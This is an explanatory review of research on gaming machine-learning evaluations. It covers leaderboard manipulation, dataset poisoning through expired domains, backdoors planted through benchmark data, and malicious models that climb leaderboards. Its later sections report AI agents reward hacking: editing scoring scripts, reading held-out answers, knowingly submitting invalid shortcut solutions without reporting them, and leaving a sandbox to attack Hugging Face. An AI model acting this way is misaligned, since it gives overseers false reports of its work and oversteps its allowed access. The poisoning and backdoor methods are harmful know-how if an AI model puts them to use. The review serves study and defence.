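Singh and colleagues measured the effect by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

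LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error and so showed no real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from random differences. If the margins are 95% intervals, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would be rated a little over 20 points too high on average.

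LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, which showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants but about 50 from testing 20, and these figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrived. This is compatible with the larger estimate from the identical copies, because more votes per variant leave less noise to exploit.

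The disagreement is partly about what counts as a distortion. If the variants really differ, private testing helps a company find the one that visitors like best, and LMArena considers that a proper use of the site. The published rating is then higher partly because the model is better. But Singh and colleagues showed in another simulation that a rival that can test only one version may rank lower even if its models are better on average.

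Private testing also gives companies data. In the Cohere experiment, going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts the company collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues then trained models on different data mixtures and found that raising the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of test questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. Fresh votes wouldn't remove this kind of advantage, because new visitors ask similar questions.

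LMArena denied that it had favoured large companies or kept its policy secret. It had published rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and said any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It didn't dispute the count of 27, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* still included when it appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

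The site, now called Arena, sets out its current rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026. Companies may still test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before release. Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have arrived after release, but does not say how many. How much this helps depends on whether Arena still counts the old votes. If it pooled 2,000 new votes with 3,000 from private testing, about three-fifths of the original bias would remain. A rating from the new votes alone would have none of that bias, for the same reason that an untouched test set gives an unbiased score.

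### Rankings and scores

Hardt, who had helped develop both the attack and the defences, later argued that benchmarks had worked anyway. "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did," Hardt wrote in an article introducing a book of the same name, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Princeton University Press gave 6 October 2026 as the publication date of Hardt's book.

Hardt's main evidence is that model rankings carry over to new data much better than accuracy figures do. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a data set of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but differs from it in as many other ways as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the order was the same again. This is reassuring for a team choosing among candidates, because it needs the right order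 more than the right error rates. But those designs came from researchers trying to build better classifiers. A list of labels from a majority-vote attack would rank high on the old leaderboard without having any accuracy that could carry over to a new one.

Hardt is less confident about language models. They train on huge amounts of internet text, so nobody outside the developer can be sure how much of it resembles the test, and a worse model may win because its training prepared it better. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking are also less stable, since adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones. To correct for differences in preparation, Hardt recommends training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test. Outside testers often can't do this with commercial models.

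## Attacks on published splits and validation sets, from 2023

An attacker who knows where two models disagree may need to change only 51 labels in 10,000 to reverse their ranking, but must first gain write access to the validation set. Many teams use validation data that somebody else prepared or hosts, which can make that access easier to gain.

People who publish datasets on sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face often divide them into training, validation and test sets in advance, so that everyone's results are comparable. In *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack* (April 2026), Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues pointed out that hundreds of projects reuse the same splits. Whoever controls the files can therefore influence model selection in all of those projects.

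When a company trains a model for a customer, the customer often uploads the validation data, and an attacker could also tamper with it during the upload. The company might tamper with the data too, since it earns more if the customer's model needs more computing time. Pajola and colleagues present both scenarios as plausible but don't cite a case of either.

### Web datasets that change after publication

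A dataset can also change even if nobody edits the publisher's files. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, because distributing the images would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images from the original sites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider can exploit this cheaply.

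When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can take it over. An attacker who buys an expired domain can serve new pictures from the old addresses, while the publisher's list and labels stay the same. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the publisher and later users see different pictures at the same address.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" (2023) reports that, among ten datasets checked in 2022, older ones were more exposed to attackers who buy expired domains. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M, a 2021 collection of captioned images. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, another face dataset, or 0.05% of LAION-400M. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any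 of the ten.

Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests to find out whether people still downloaded the data. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they returned only an error message. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

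The study was about training data, where poisoning a tiny share of the examples can do a lot of harm. When Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a local copy of LAION-400M, the trained model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted in 60% of trials. The same purchase would achieve much less against a validation set. Suppose model A leads model B on a validation set of 10,000 images, and an attacker controls 0.61% of them. The attacker can't change the labels, but can replace each of the 61 images with one that A gets wrong and B gets right. Most of these replacements would cut A's lead by one image, so together they could overturn a lead of about 0.6 percentage points. With LAION-400M's 0.05%, the attacker could overturn a lead of only 0.05 points.

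Datasets drawn from Wikipedia are vulnerable in a different way, because Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its English articles twice a month and copies them in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when an article would be copied. A malicious edit made just before that time stays in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page. They estimated from the speed of past corrections that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, though bans and limits on editing would probably keep an attacker from reaching that share. A validation set built from the snapshot would also contain the edits.

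Publishers can stop split-view poisoning by listing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six of the datasets began to include hashes, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. But many images change for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals, so a user who required a match would have to discard the other 1.8 million.

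Three large datasets that appeared after the study's first version still had no hashes. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a collection of disaster and accident photographs that its publishers still distribute as links. The download program replaces dead links with others from the list and checks that each file has arrived complete, but it can't verify that a picture is the one originally labelled. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the problem by archiving the images themselves, which is simpler for pictures that are out of copyright.

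### MOSHI and the hijack metric

In *Moshi Moshi?*, Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues (2025) tried to change which model a team selects, which none of these studies did. They present their method, MOSHI (short for "model selection hijacking"), as the first attack on model selection. It changes only the validation set and leaves the training set, the candidates and the scorer alone. The same five researchers give a shorter account of this work in the 2026 paper.

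The attacker picks a *hijack metric*, a property they want to be as high as possible in the selected model. Petrucci and colleagues tried four: the model's loss on the clean validation set, its prediction time, its energy use as estimated by a chip simulator, and its number of active neurons. The last is a stand-in for energy use, because some chips save power by skipping inactive neurons.

In both versions of the attack, the attacker can read the training set and can read and replace validation examples. The *white-box* attacker also has the trained candidates, while the *black-box* attacker knows only the candidates' designs and uses substitute models. These experiments don't match the 2026 abstract, which describes an attack "without any access to training data, model internals, or system configuration".

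MOSHI makes its false examples with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. The first compresses an example into a short code, and the second rebuilds the example from the code. After training, the second network can turn random codes into new examples. Ordinary training minimises the reconstruction error, L_rec, and a penalty, L_KL, that keeps the codes close to a standard random distribution.

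MOSHI adds a term that depends on the candidates. If candidate c has the value m_c on the hijack metric, its weight is

α_c = (m_max − m_c) / (m_max − m_min),

where m_max and m_min are the highest and lowest values among the candidates. If three candidates take 1, 2 and 5 milliseconds per prediction and the attacker wants the slowest, their weights are 1, 0.75 and 0. The new term is the weighted average of the candidates' losses on the generated examples,

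H = (1/k) Σ_c α_c L_c,

where k is the number of candidates and L_c is the loss of candidate c. The autoencoder then trains to minimise (L_rec + L_KL − H)². The intention is to make H large, so that the fast candidates do badly on the false examples and the slow one wins.

The formula doesn't quite do that, because it gives the slowest candidate a weight of 0, so H doesn't depend on how well that candidate does. An image on which all three candidates fail also raises H, and the attack then works only if the slowest candidate's loss happens to rise less than the others'.

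The square also causes a problem because it makes training push H towards the sum of L_rec and L_KL instead of making H as large as possible. If L_rec and L_KL add up to 5 and H is 3, the objective is 4. Raising H to 5 reduces the objective to 0, but raising it to 8 increases the objective to 9. Petrucci and colleagues noticed that H and the reconstruction error followed the same trend during training, and concluded that a strong attack conflicts with realistic examples. That may be true, but the squared objective would tend to make H and the reconstruction error rise and fall together anyway.

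### What MOSHI achieved

Petrucci and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks. They used 180 candidate networks for MNIST's handwritten digits, 42 for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs and 16 for Speech Commands, a collection of one-second recordings of 35 spoken words. The MNIST candidates differed in number of layers, layer width and learning rate. The team attacked each full set of candidates and also smaller groups, such as those with the same learning rate.

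The table compares the model chosen on a completely false validation set with the one chosen on the real set, for the full sets of candidates. A ratio of 1 means no change, and the attacker wants a ratio above 1. Each cell gives the white-box result first, then the black-box result.

| Task | Loss | Prediction time | Energy | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.27, 21.27 | 3.82, 3.82 | 1.24, 1.24 | 6.29, 6.29 |
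| CIFAR-10 | 1.12, 1.18 | 0.77, 1.00 | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.03, 1.03 |
| Speech Commands | 4.14, 2.32 | 0.80, 0.80 | not measured | 0.63, 0.81 |

The attack meant to increase prediction time instead reduced it on CIFAR-10 in the white-box setting, where the model chosen under attack took 0.77 times as long as the original choice. It also reduced prediction time on Speech Commands in both settings. The abstract nevertheless reports an average increase of 83.33%, averaged over the six ratios in the table. MNIST accounts for all of that increase, since the other four ratios average 0.84, a decrease of 16%.

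The other headline figure is an average success rate of 75.42%. An attack counts as successful if the model chosen under attack has a higher hijack metric than the model chosen on clean data. The figure is an unweighted average of 66 table entries, so one attack on the full set of MNIST candidates counts as much as 18 attacks on smaller groups.

The average success rate is about 99% when the attacker wants a higher loss, but this target is very easy. The clean winner has the lowest loss on the clean validation set by definition, so choosing any other candidate counts as a success. A random choice from the same groups of candidates would succeed about 91% of the time. The success rate is about 81% for energy and 62% for both prediction time and active neurons. If the clean winner had average speed, a random choice would be slower about half the time, so 62% is not strong evidence that the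 attacker controls the result.

The MNIST results may also have a simple explanation. The attack chose the same network for all four hijack metrics in both settings, and that network may have failed to learn anything. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a log loss of 2.3 on any image. A well-trained network has a low loss on real digits but can have a much higher one on a meaningless image, because it may confidently predict a digit that doesn't match the label. Meaningless images could therefore favour the useless network even if nobody designed them to. The loss ratio fits this explanation, since 2.3 is 21 times 0.11, which is a plausible loss for a good network on this task.

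A comparison with random noise would test this, but Petrucci and colleagues don't report one. They also don't compare MOSHI with simply changing labels. A white-box attacker could keep the real images and relabel each one with the slowest candidate's prediction. That candidate would then make no mistakes on the validation set, so if the team selects by counting mistakes, no other candidate can beat it. If its real accuracy is 95%, only 5% of the labels need to change, and usually far fewer would be enough. Without a comparison with relabeling, it isn't clear what the autoencoder adds.

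Petrucci and colleagues also tried replacing only 10%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the validation set. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they saw no clear advantage in replacing all of it. On Speech Commands, the results were erratic, and the attacks on active neurons often led to a model with fewer active neurons. Even the smallest rate, 10%, is about twenty times the share of labels changed in the 51-label example.

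Petrucci and colleagues acknowledge that the false examples look little or nothing like real ones, so anyone who looked at a few dozen images would probably notice something was wrong. They suggest that an automatic detector might stop the attack, but that later versions could produce more realistic examples. They haven't tested the attack on cross-validation, in which the false examples would also be used for training.

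Pajola and colleagues write that the attack had a negligible effect on classification performance except when the attacker aimed for a higher loss. This is hard to reconcile with the MNIST results in the 2025 paper. If every attack chose the same network, the slow network also had 21 times the loss, and a clean test set would have exposed it immediately.

A hijack metric could still matter when several candidates have almost the same error but differ widely in energy use or speed. An attacker could then make the slowest or least efficient one win by changing only a few validation examples, and the team would see almost no loss of accuracy. MOSHI didn't demonstrate this. On CIFAR-10, the models selected under attack used about 1% more energy than the originals and were no slower.

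### Poisoned data that raises a benchmark score

MOSHI's attacker is limited to the candidates a team has already trained. A benchmark's publisher may also be able to influence the training, because developers look for data that will raise their scores. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) showed how an attacker could use that incentive to plant a backdoor.

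In a BenchDoor attack, the attacker publishes data that both improves a model's benchmark score and teaches it the backdoor. The attack does nothing unless the developer trains on that data. Wu and colleagues tested it on two small language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, with three tasks:

- In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the trigger was writing the options as "(A)" instead of "A.", and the backdoor made the model choose the first option.
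- In TweetEval, which asks whether a tweet is positive, neutral or negative, the model learned to label any text about AI as negative.
- In FalseReject, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests on sensitive topics, the model learned to refuse requests about preventing self-harm or overdoses.

They poisoned 5%, 10% and 2% of the data respectively. The table gives the range of results across the three tasks and two models. Attack success is how often a new input containing the trigger produced the attacker's chosen behaviour.

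| What the attacker poisons | What the developer trains on | Gain in score (points) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | That training data | 2.3 to 37.3 | 92% to 100% |
| Test set only | The test set | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87% to 100% |
| Test set only | Paraphrases of the test set | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94% to 100% |
| Test set only | Paraphrases, minus those too close to the test set | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90% to 100% |
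| Training data, with a shortcut also added to the test set | That training data | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82% to 100% |

The score improved in all 30 combinations, but only the first row uses an unmodified test set. In the next three rows, the developer trained on the test questions or paraphrases of them, so the score would not have been a held-out result even without the attack. Some developers do this, by accident or on purpose. Removing training examples that share too much wording with the test set is a common precaution, but the fourth row shows that it doesn't remove the backdoor. Paraphrasing removed triggers made of rare words but almost always kept the option format and the topic of AI.

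The last row is the most troubling for a developer who has carefully kept training and test data separate. The attacker introduced each MMLU question with one of four wordings of the same instruction, and each wording matched a position of the right answer. The models learned this pattern from the training data and scored over 99% on a test set that shared it. A second test set from an unrelated source would expose the problem, because the wording wouldn't indicate the answer there.

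The attack in the first row relies on genuine scores. Wu and colleagues found that training on the poisoned dataset raised MMLU accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.6 for Gemma, compared with models that had no additional training. These gains could come entirely from the 95% of the data that was clean. When they increased the share of poison, the gains on an unmodified test shrank. A developer choosing between the poisoned dataset and an equally good clean one would therefore tend to prefer the clean one, so the attack is more likely to succeed where no clean alternative exists.

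Wu and colleagues didn't test whether developers would adopt the data, and they ran each combination only once. The backdoor was also much weaker with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It worked on 30% of triggered inputs for one model and 7% for another.

Wu and colleagues report that two existing filters missed almost all the poison. One removes text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other removes examples on which the trained model has a high loss. The loss filter failed because the poisoned examples had lower losses than clean ones, with perfect separation on two of the three tasks. A filter that removed the examples with the lowest losses would have caught them, as the researchers partly acknowledge, though an attacker who expected such a filter could presumably adjust the poison.

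A related attack doesn't require training the underlying model further. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, studied coding agents that repeatedly test themselves on benchmarks and rewrite their own instructions and tools. The attacker can't change the agent but can supply benchmarks that contain insecure code or encourage the agent to write it. Roesner and Kohno then checked whether later versions of the agent wrote the same kind of insecure code on unrelated tasks. Some attacks worked and others failed, depending on the vulnerability, the benchmark and the model.

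### Leaderboards as a way to spread malicious models

An attacker can also publish a finished model and rely on a leaderboard to attract users. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) surveys 24 leaderboards for models that generate or process text, images, speech or video. Of the 15 that used fixed tests, it lists 8 as both publishing their test data and accepting outside submissions. Anyone could train a model on those tests and submit it.

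Their method, TrojanClimb, starts from a good public model and trains it further to minimise a weighted sum of up to four losses. One teaches the malicious behaviour, and another preserves the model's general usefulness. A third controls its benchmark score:

L_bench = |λ_r − L_test|,

where L_test is the model's average loss on the public test data and λ_r is the loss needed for rank r. The attacker can aim for second place, for example, if first place might attract too much attention. The fourth loss is for leaderboards based on votes. It makes the model's answers recognisable, so that the attacker can vote for them even though the site hides the models' names.

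Suri and colleagues tried this on four kinds of model. They calculated where each poisoned model would have ranked, without submitting any to a real leaderboard.

| Model type and malicious behaviour | Rank before | Rank after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search: prefers negative documents about a chosen company | 57 | 26 | 98% |
| Text search: prefers documents with a chosen link | 57 | 34 | 94% |
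| Text generation: adds a phishing link to summaries of product reviews | 59 | 27 | 90% |
| Text generation: gives children's poems a US theme | 59 | 39 | 83% |
| Speech: sounds sleepy when it says "Amazon" | 15 | 20 | 99% |
| Images: adds a Nike logo when the request mentions a boy | 6 | 4 | 97% |

The large improvements came from training on the test data. For text generation, Suri and colleagues trained the model on 198 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and only 100 poisoned examples, then ranked it by its GPQA score alone. The speech leaderboard didn't disclose its reference recordings, so they couldn't train on them, and the speech model fell five places. The image model rose two places without such training, but on a leaderboard that Suri and colleagues built themselves. It fell on a second measure, which assessed image quality.

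In simulations of vote-based leaderboards, the attacker could recognise the poisoned model's answers almost perfectly. For example, the text model began its review summaries with "product summary:". Suri and colleagues didn't simulate the voting itself, so these results show that an attacker would know which answers to vote for, but not how much the votes would change the model's rank.

It is also uncertain how many people would download the resulting model. In May 2025, one individual's compressed version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads on Hugging Face, almost as many as the original's 316,000. Modified versions of existing models made up about 38% of all downloads of text-generation models there. People do download models from strangers, but these figures don't show that leaderboard rankings led them to it.

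Suri and colleagues recommend that leaderboards keep most of their test data confidential. This would prevent attackers from training on the test data, the method that produced the largest gains in rank. But an attacker could still start from a model that already ranks highly and try to change it as little as possible. A confidential test would reveal the phishing link only if it included a prompt for a summary of product reviews and someone checked the answer for links.

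## AI agents that can change or read what scores them, 2025 and 2026

An outsider has to get control of a published dataset's files before tampering with them. An *AI agent*, a language model that can run programs and edit files by itself, often has that control from the start. Suppose the spam team gives an agent a folder with the training emails, the validation emails and the scoring script, and asks for the lowest validation error it can get. The agent writes the training code, trains candidate filters, scores them with the script and keeps the best one, perhaps repeating this hundreds of times in a night. It could also edit the script or read the validation labels, and either would lower the reported error faster than building a better filter.

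Training can make agents more likely to do this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Some of that behaviour may be *reward hacking*, which scores well without doing the task as intended. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that developers have reported reward hacking in their own recent leading models.

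*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found early cases of cheating by OpenAI's model o3. On one set of research tasks, METR looked for unusually high scores and found that some came from cheating in three kinds of task. It then read every run of those three kinds and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed. On another set, where no score could exceed 1, it used a second model to look for suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms.

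NIST reports that some of the agents METR studied had changed the tests or the scoring code, and some had found the answers used to check their work. It also reports that Scale AI, another outside tester, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

Later agents went further to find answers. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 Anthropic report in which Claude Opus 4.6 located an encrypted set of answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left the isolated environment they were meant to stay in and attacked Hugging Face (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

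### A scorer inside the agent's workspace

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured tampering with the scorer separately from reading the held-out data. In each run, an agent gets a fresh folder with a training script, a scoring script and the data, and proposes edits to the files. The system applies the edits, trains the model and scores it. It also logs which files the training script opens, checks whether the scoring script has changed, and computes a second score with a reference script.

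There were three tasks: predicting credit risk from a table, classifying CIFAR-10's small photographs, and judging whether sentences are positive or negative. Atinafu and Cohen used two small language models, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen with 7 billion. They compared four access regimes:

- The agent can edit the scorer, and the training script can read the held-out data.
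- The agent can edit its copy of the scorer, but the official score comes from untouched code outside the folder.
- The training script can't read the held-out data, but the agent can edit the scorer.
- Both protections apply.

They first ran a script that always attempts both attacks, 120 times per regime for each language model. They then ran two types of unscripted agent, 120 times each, with a prompt that asked for a better score and didn't mention tampering. The results were the same for both language models.

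| Protection | Script tampers with scorer | Script uses held-out data in training | Unscripted agents compromise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| External scorer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Held-out data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted results show that each protection stops one attack and leaves the other untouched. They are weak evidence of how well the protections would resist other attacks, because all 120 runs used the same script. Atinafu and Cohen excluded attempts to break out of the workspace. Their file log can also miss reads by any separate program that the training script starts, and they propose stronger operating system controls to fix this.

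The log has no record of the unscripted agents opening held-out files during training, but they edited the scorer in half of the runs. These edits pushed reported scores well above the reference scores. Agents can still make such edits when the official score comes from the external scorer, but the edits don't change that score.

The 50% figure may describe one of the two agent types more than it describes agents in general. Each type supplied half of the runs, so the rate would be exactly 50% if one type always edited the scorer and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen don't break the result down by type, and they report the rate as 0.5, which may be rounded. But if each run were an independent coin toss, exactly 120 edits in 240 runs would occur only about 5% of the time for one language model, and about once in 400 times for both. It is also odd that two models of such different sizes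 should tamper equally often, unless the agent program or its prompt was responsible. The experiment is good evidence that an external scorer helps, but weak evidence of how often another agent would tamper.

To check for false alarms, Atinafu and Cohen ran a control agent that made no edits. Their detectors never flagged it for tampering in 960 runs. In 11 of the 240 runs without protection, its reported score differed from the reference score, and the system labelled these runs inconclusive. Treating every mismatch as tampering would therefore produce some false alarms.

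Both protections together added about 2% to the control agent's median running time. With the unscripted agents, runs under the two regimes that used an external scorer took 25% to 31% longer than unprotected runs, while blocking the held-out data alone added only a few per cent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger slowdown to extra rounds of scoring and checking. The slowdown may be smaller for an agent that trains for days, since scoring usually takes much less time than training, but Atinafu and Cohen didn't test this.

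### A locked scorer and a shortcut in the data

Prasad and colleagues built BaitBench to study what agents do when they can't edit the scorer. The agent gets a training set, a public test set and a read-only scoring program, and repeatedly changes its solution to improve the public score. Because the agent uses that score to choose what to keep, the public test set functions as a validation set. The researchers also score the final solution on a set the agent never sees.

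All the data are synthetic, with 50 numerical features per row, and each of the three tasks has its own shortcut:

- In *entity overlap*, each row belongs to an entity, such as a customer, and the public set contains the same entities as the training set. The hidden set contains new ones.
- In *near-duplicates*, each public row has four almost identical rows in the training set with exactly the same answer. The hidden rows have none.
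- In *no signal*, the answers are coin flips, so no model can be more than 50% accurate on fresh data except by luck.

The first task shows how a scorer can pick the wrong model even when no one has tampered with it. About 40% of the variance in the answers comes from the features, 40% from a fixed offset for each entity, and 20% from noise. A regression on the features can learn only the features' effect. A lookup model that averages an entity's four training answers captures both the features' effect and the entity's offset, but for a new entity it can only guess the overall average. The table gives each model's approximate root-mean-square error in standard deviations of the answer, assuming enough data to learn the features' effect.

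| Model | Public set | Hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on features | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Lookup by entity | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Regression plus entity offsets | 0.50 | 0.77 |

A team that compared only the first two would choose the lookup model and get the worse predictor for new customers. Locking the scorer wouldn't help, because it already computes the public errors correctly. The lock protects one of the four assumptions behind held-out validation, but the shortcut breaks a different one, that the examples come from the population of interest. Blocking access to the held-out data, as in RewardHackingAgents, wouldn't help either, because the lookup model needs only the training answers, which the agent is supposed to use, and the entity names on the rows it predicts.

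BaitBench also left the public answers readable. It told agents to use them only through the scorer but did not enforce the rule. On the no-signal task, agents often read these answers and used them to score candidates or search for good combinations of models.

### How often the agents used the shortcuts

Prasad and colleagues ran each of seven agents 180 times across the three tasks and three dataset sizes. Half the runs included a *validity rule*, which told the agent not to count an improvement that depended on leakage, duplication, entity overlap or similar shortcuts. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether each final solution was reward hacking. Averaged over both judges, the reward hacking rate was 57.1%.

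| Agent's model | All runs | Without validity rule | With validity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |

Kimi's rate is low partly because 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiments. Among the other 79, its rate was 46.8%.

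The validity rule lowered the overall rate from 60.2% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4 accounted for much of the drop. DeepSeek's rate rose, but the increase could be chance. The rule had more effect on what the agents wrote. Among cases where a model used the shortcut both with and without the rule, the share in which it called the method invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. Prasad and colleagues also asked some agents to label every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, and found no consistent improvement.

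More specific rules may work better. In a small preliminary study, agents trained small language models to do well on a coding benchmark. None of four runs cheated when the rules explicitly banned training on the test data and a few other cheats, but four of five did after the researchers removed those rules. The runs differed in length and in the model being trained, so this result is only suggestive. An explicit rule also didn't stop some agents from reading BaitBench's public answers.

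On the no-signal task, the median accuracy gap between the public and hidden sets was 25 percentage points for runs judged to be reward hacking and half a point for the other runs. On the two regression tasks, the median increase in error was 1.005 for runs judged to be reward hacking and 0.012 for the others. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so the gaps don't independently confirm their verdicts.

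Other evidence also supports the overall rate, at least roughly. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third from a different developer gave a rate of 59.5%. Agreement with people was lower, at 19 of 25 clear cases, but the researchers had picked difficult cases for people to check.

### Whether a planted shortcut is cheating

BaitBench's judges counted both deliberate exploitation and "ordinary optimization" that produced a high public score and a poor hidden one as reward hacking. On the no-signal task, this can include an agent that did nothing dishonest. The smallest version has only 20 public rows, and the best of 100 random lists of answers would typically get 15 right. An agent that tried 100 models and kept the best could therefore report 75% accuracy through selection alone, or more if it used each score to design the next model, which adds adaptive overfitting. But the judges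 didn't count reading the forbidden answers as reward hacking unless it affected the final solution, so the 16.3% rate on this task is a poor measure of how often agents broke the rules.

A model with entity offsets is the right choice if entities overlap and most of next month's customers are already in the data, since a good analyst would use their past records, but the offsets are worthless if every customer will be new. Agents without the validity rule were told only to get the lowest error, not which kind of customer to expect. The third model in the error table predicts new customers as well as the honest regression does, but it would probably count as reward hacking because its public score is much better than its hidden one.

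In the smallest version, the word "optional" also overstates how good the honest alternative was, because the 80 training rows came from only 20 entities, too few to estimate the effects of 50 features reliably. Across all tasks, the reward-hacking rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, as one would expect if agents took shortcuts partly because they had no good alternative. But Prasad and colleagues didn't see this pattern on the entity-overlap task, where agents kept using the shortcut even when they had enough data for a good regression.

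Reward hacking is harder to excuse in the runs with the validity rule, which named duplication and entity overlap and prohibited keeping solutions that relied on them. More than half of those runs still counted as reward hacking. The agents often knew what they were doing. Among 681 runs that both judges called reward hacking, the agents' own writing identified the shortcut or questioned the method in 59%. In 113 runs, they explicitly questioned the method's validity but submitted the solution anyway. Prasad and colleagues also report 92% awareness, but that figure includes general remarks about overfitting, which careful analysts also make about models built without shortcuts.

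Ambiguous instructions can explain much of the apparent reward hacking in other tests. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's Astra to show its ability at chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and didn't mention it in its final reports. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what a model can work out by its own reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of five games. GPT-5.4's improvement under BaitBench's validity rule fits this explanation, but the small changes in most other models don't.

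The public score misleads a team choosing a model equally whether the agent cheated or misunderstood its instructions. The team still needs to know which happened in order to decide what to change. Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding, but they did little to stop most of BaitBench's agents from using shortcuts they had recognised.

### Do newer models cheat less?

The models in BaitBench are no longer the newest. On 1 December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that reports much lower rates for some recent ones. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%. Faisal reports the rates for other models:

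| Model or group | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Comparisons between models from the same company support the claim that newer models cheat less on these tests. Anthropic's rate fell by about ten percentage points between Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But models of the same age can still differ widely. Two of the newest Gemini 4 models on the tracker, released within a week of each other in November, had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. The order of the leading models is also uncertain, because Gray Swan repeated each test only five times and the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

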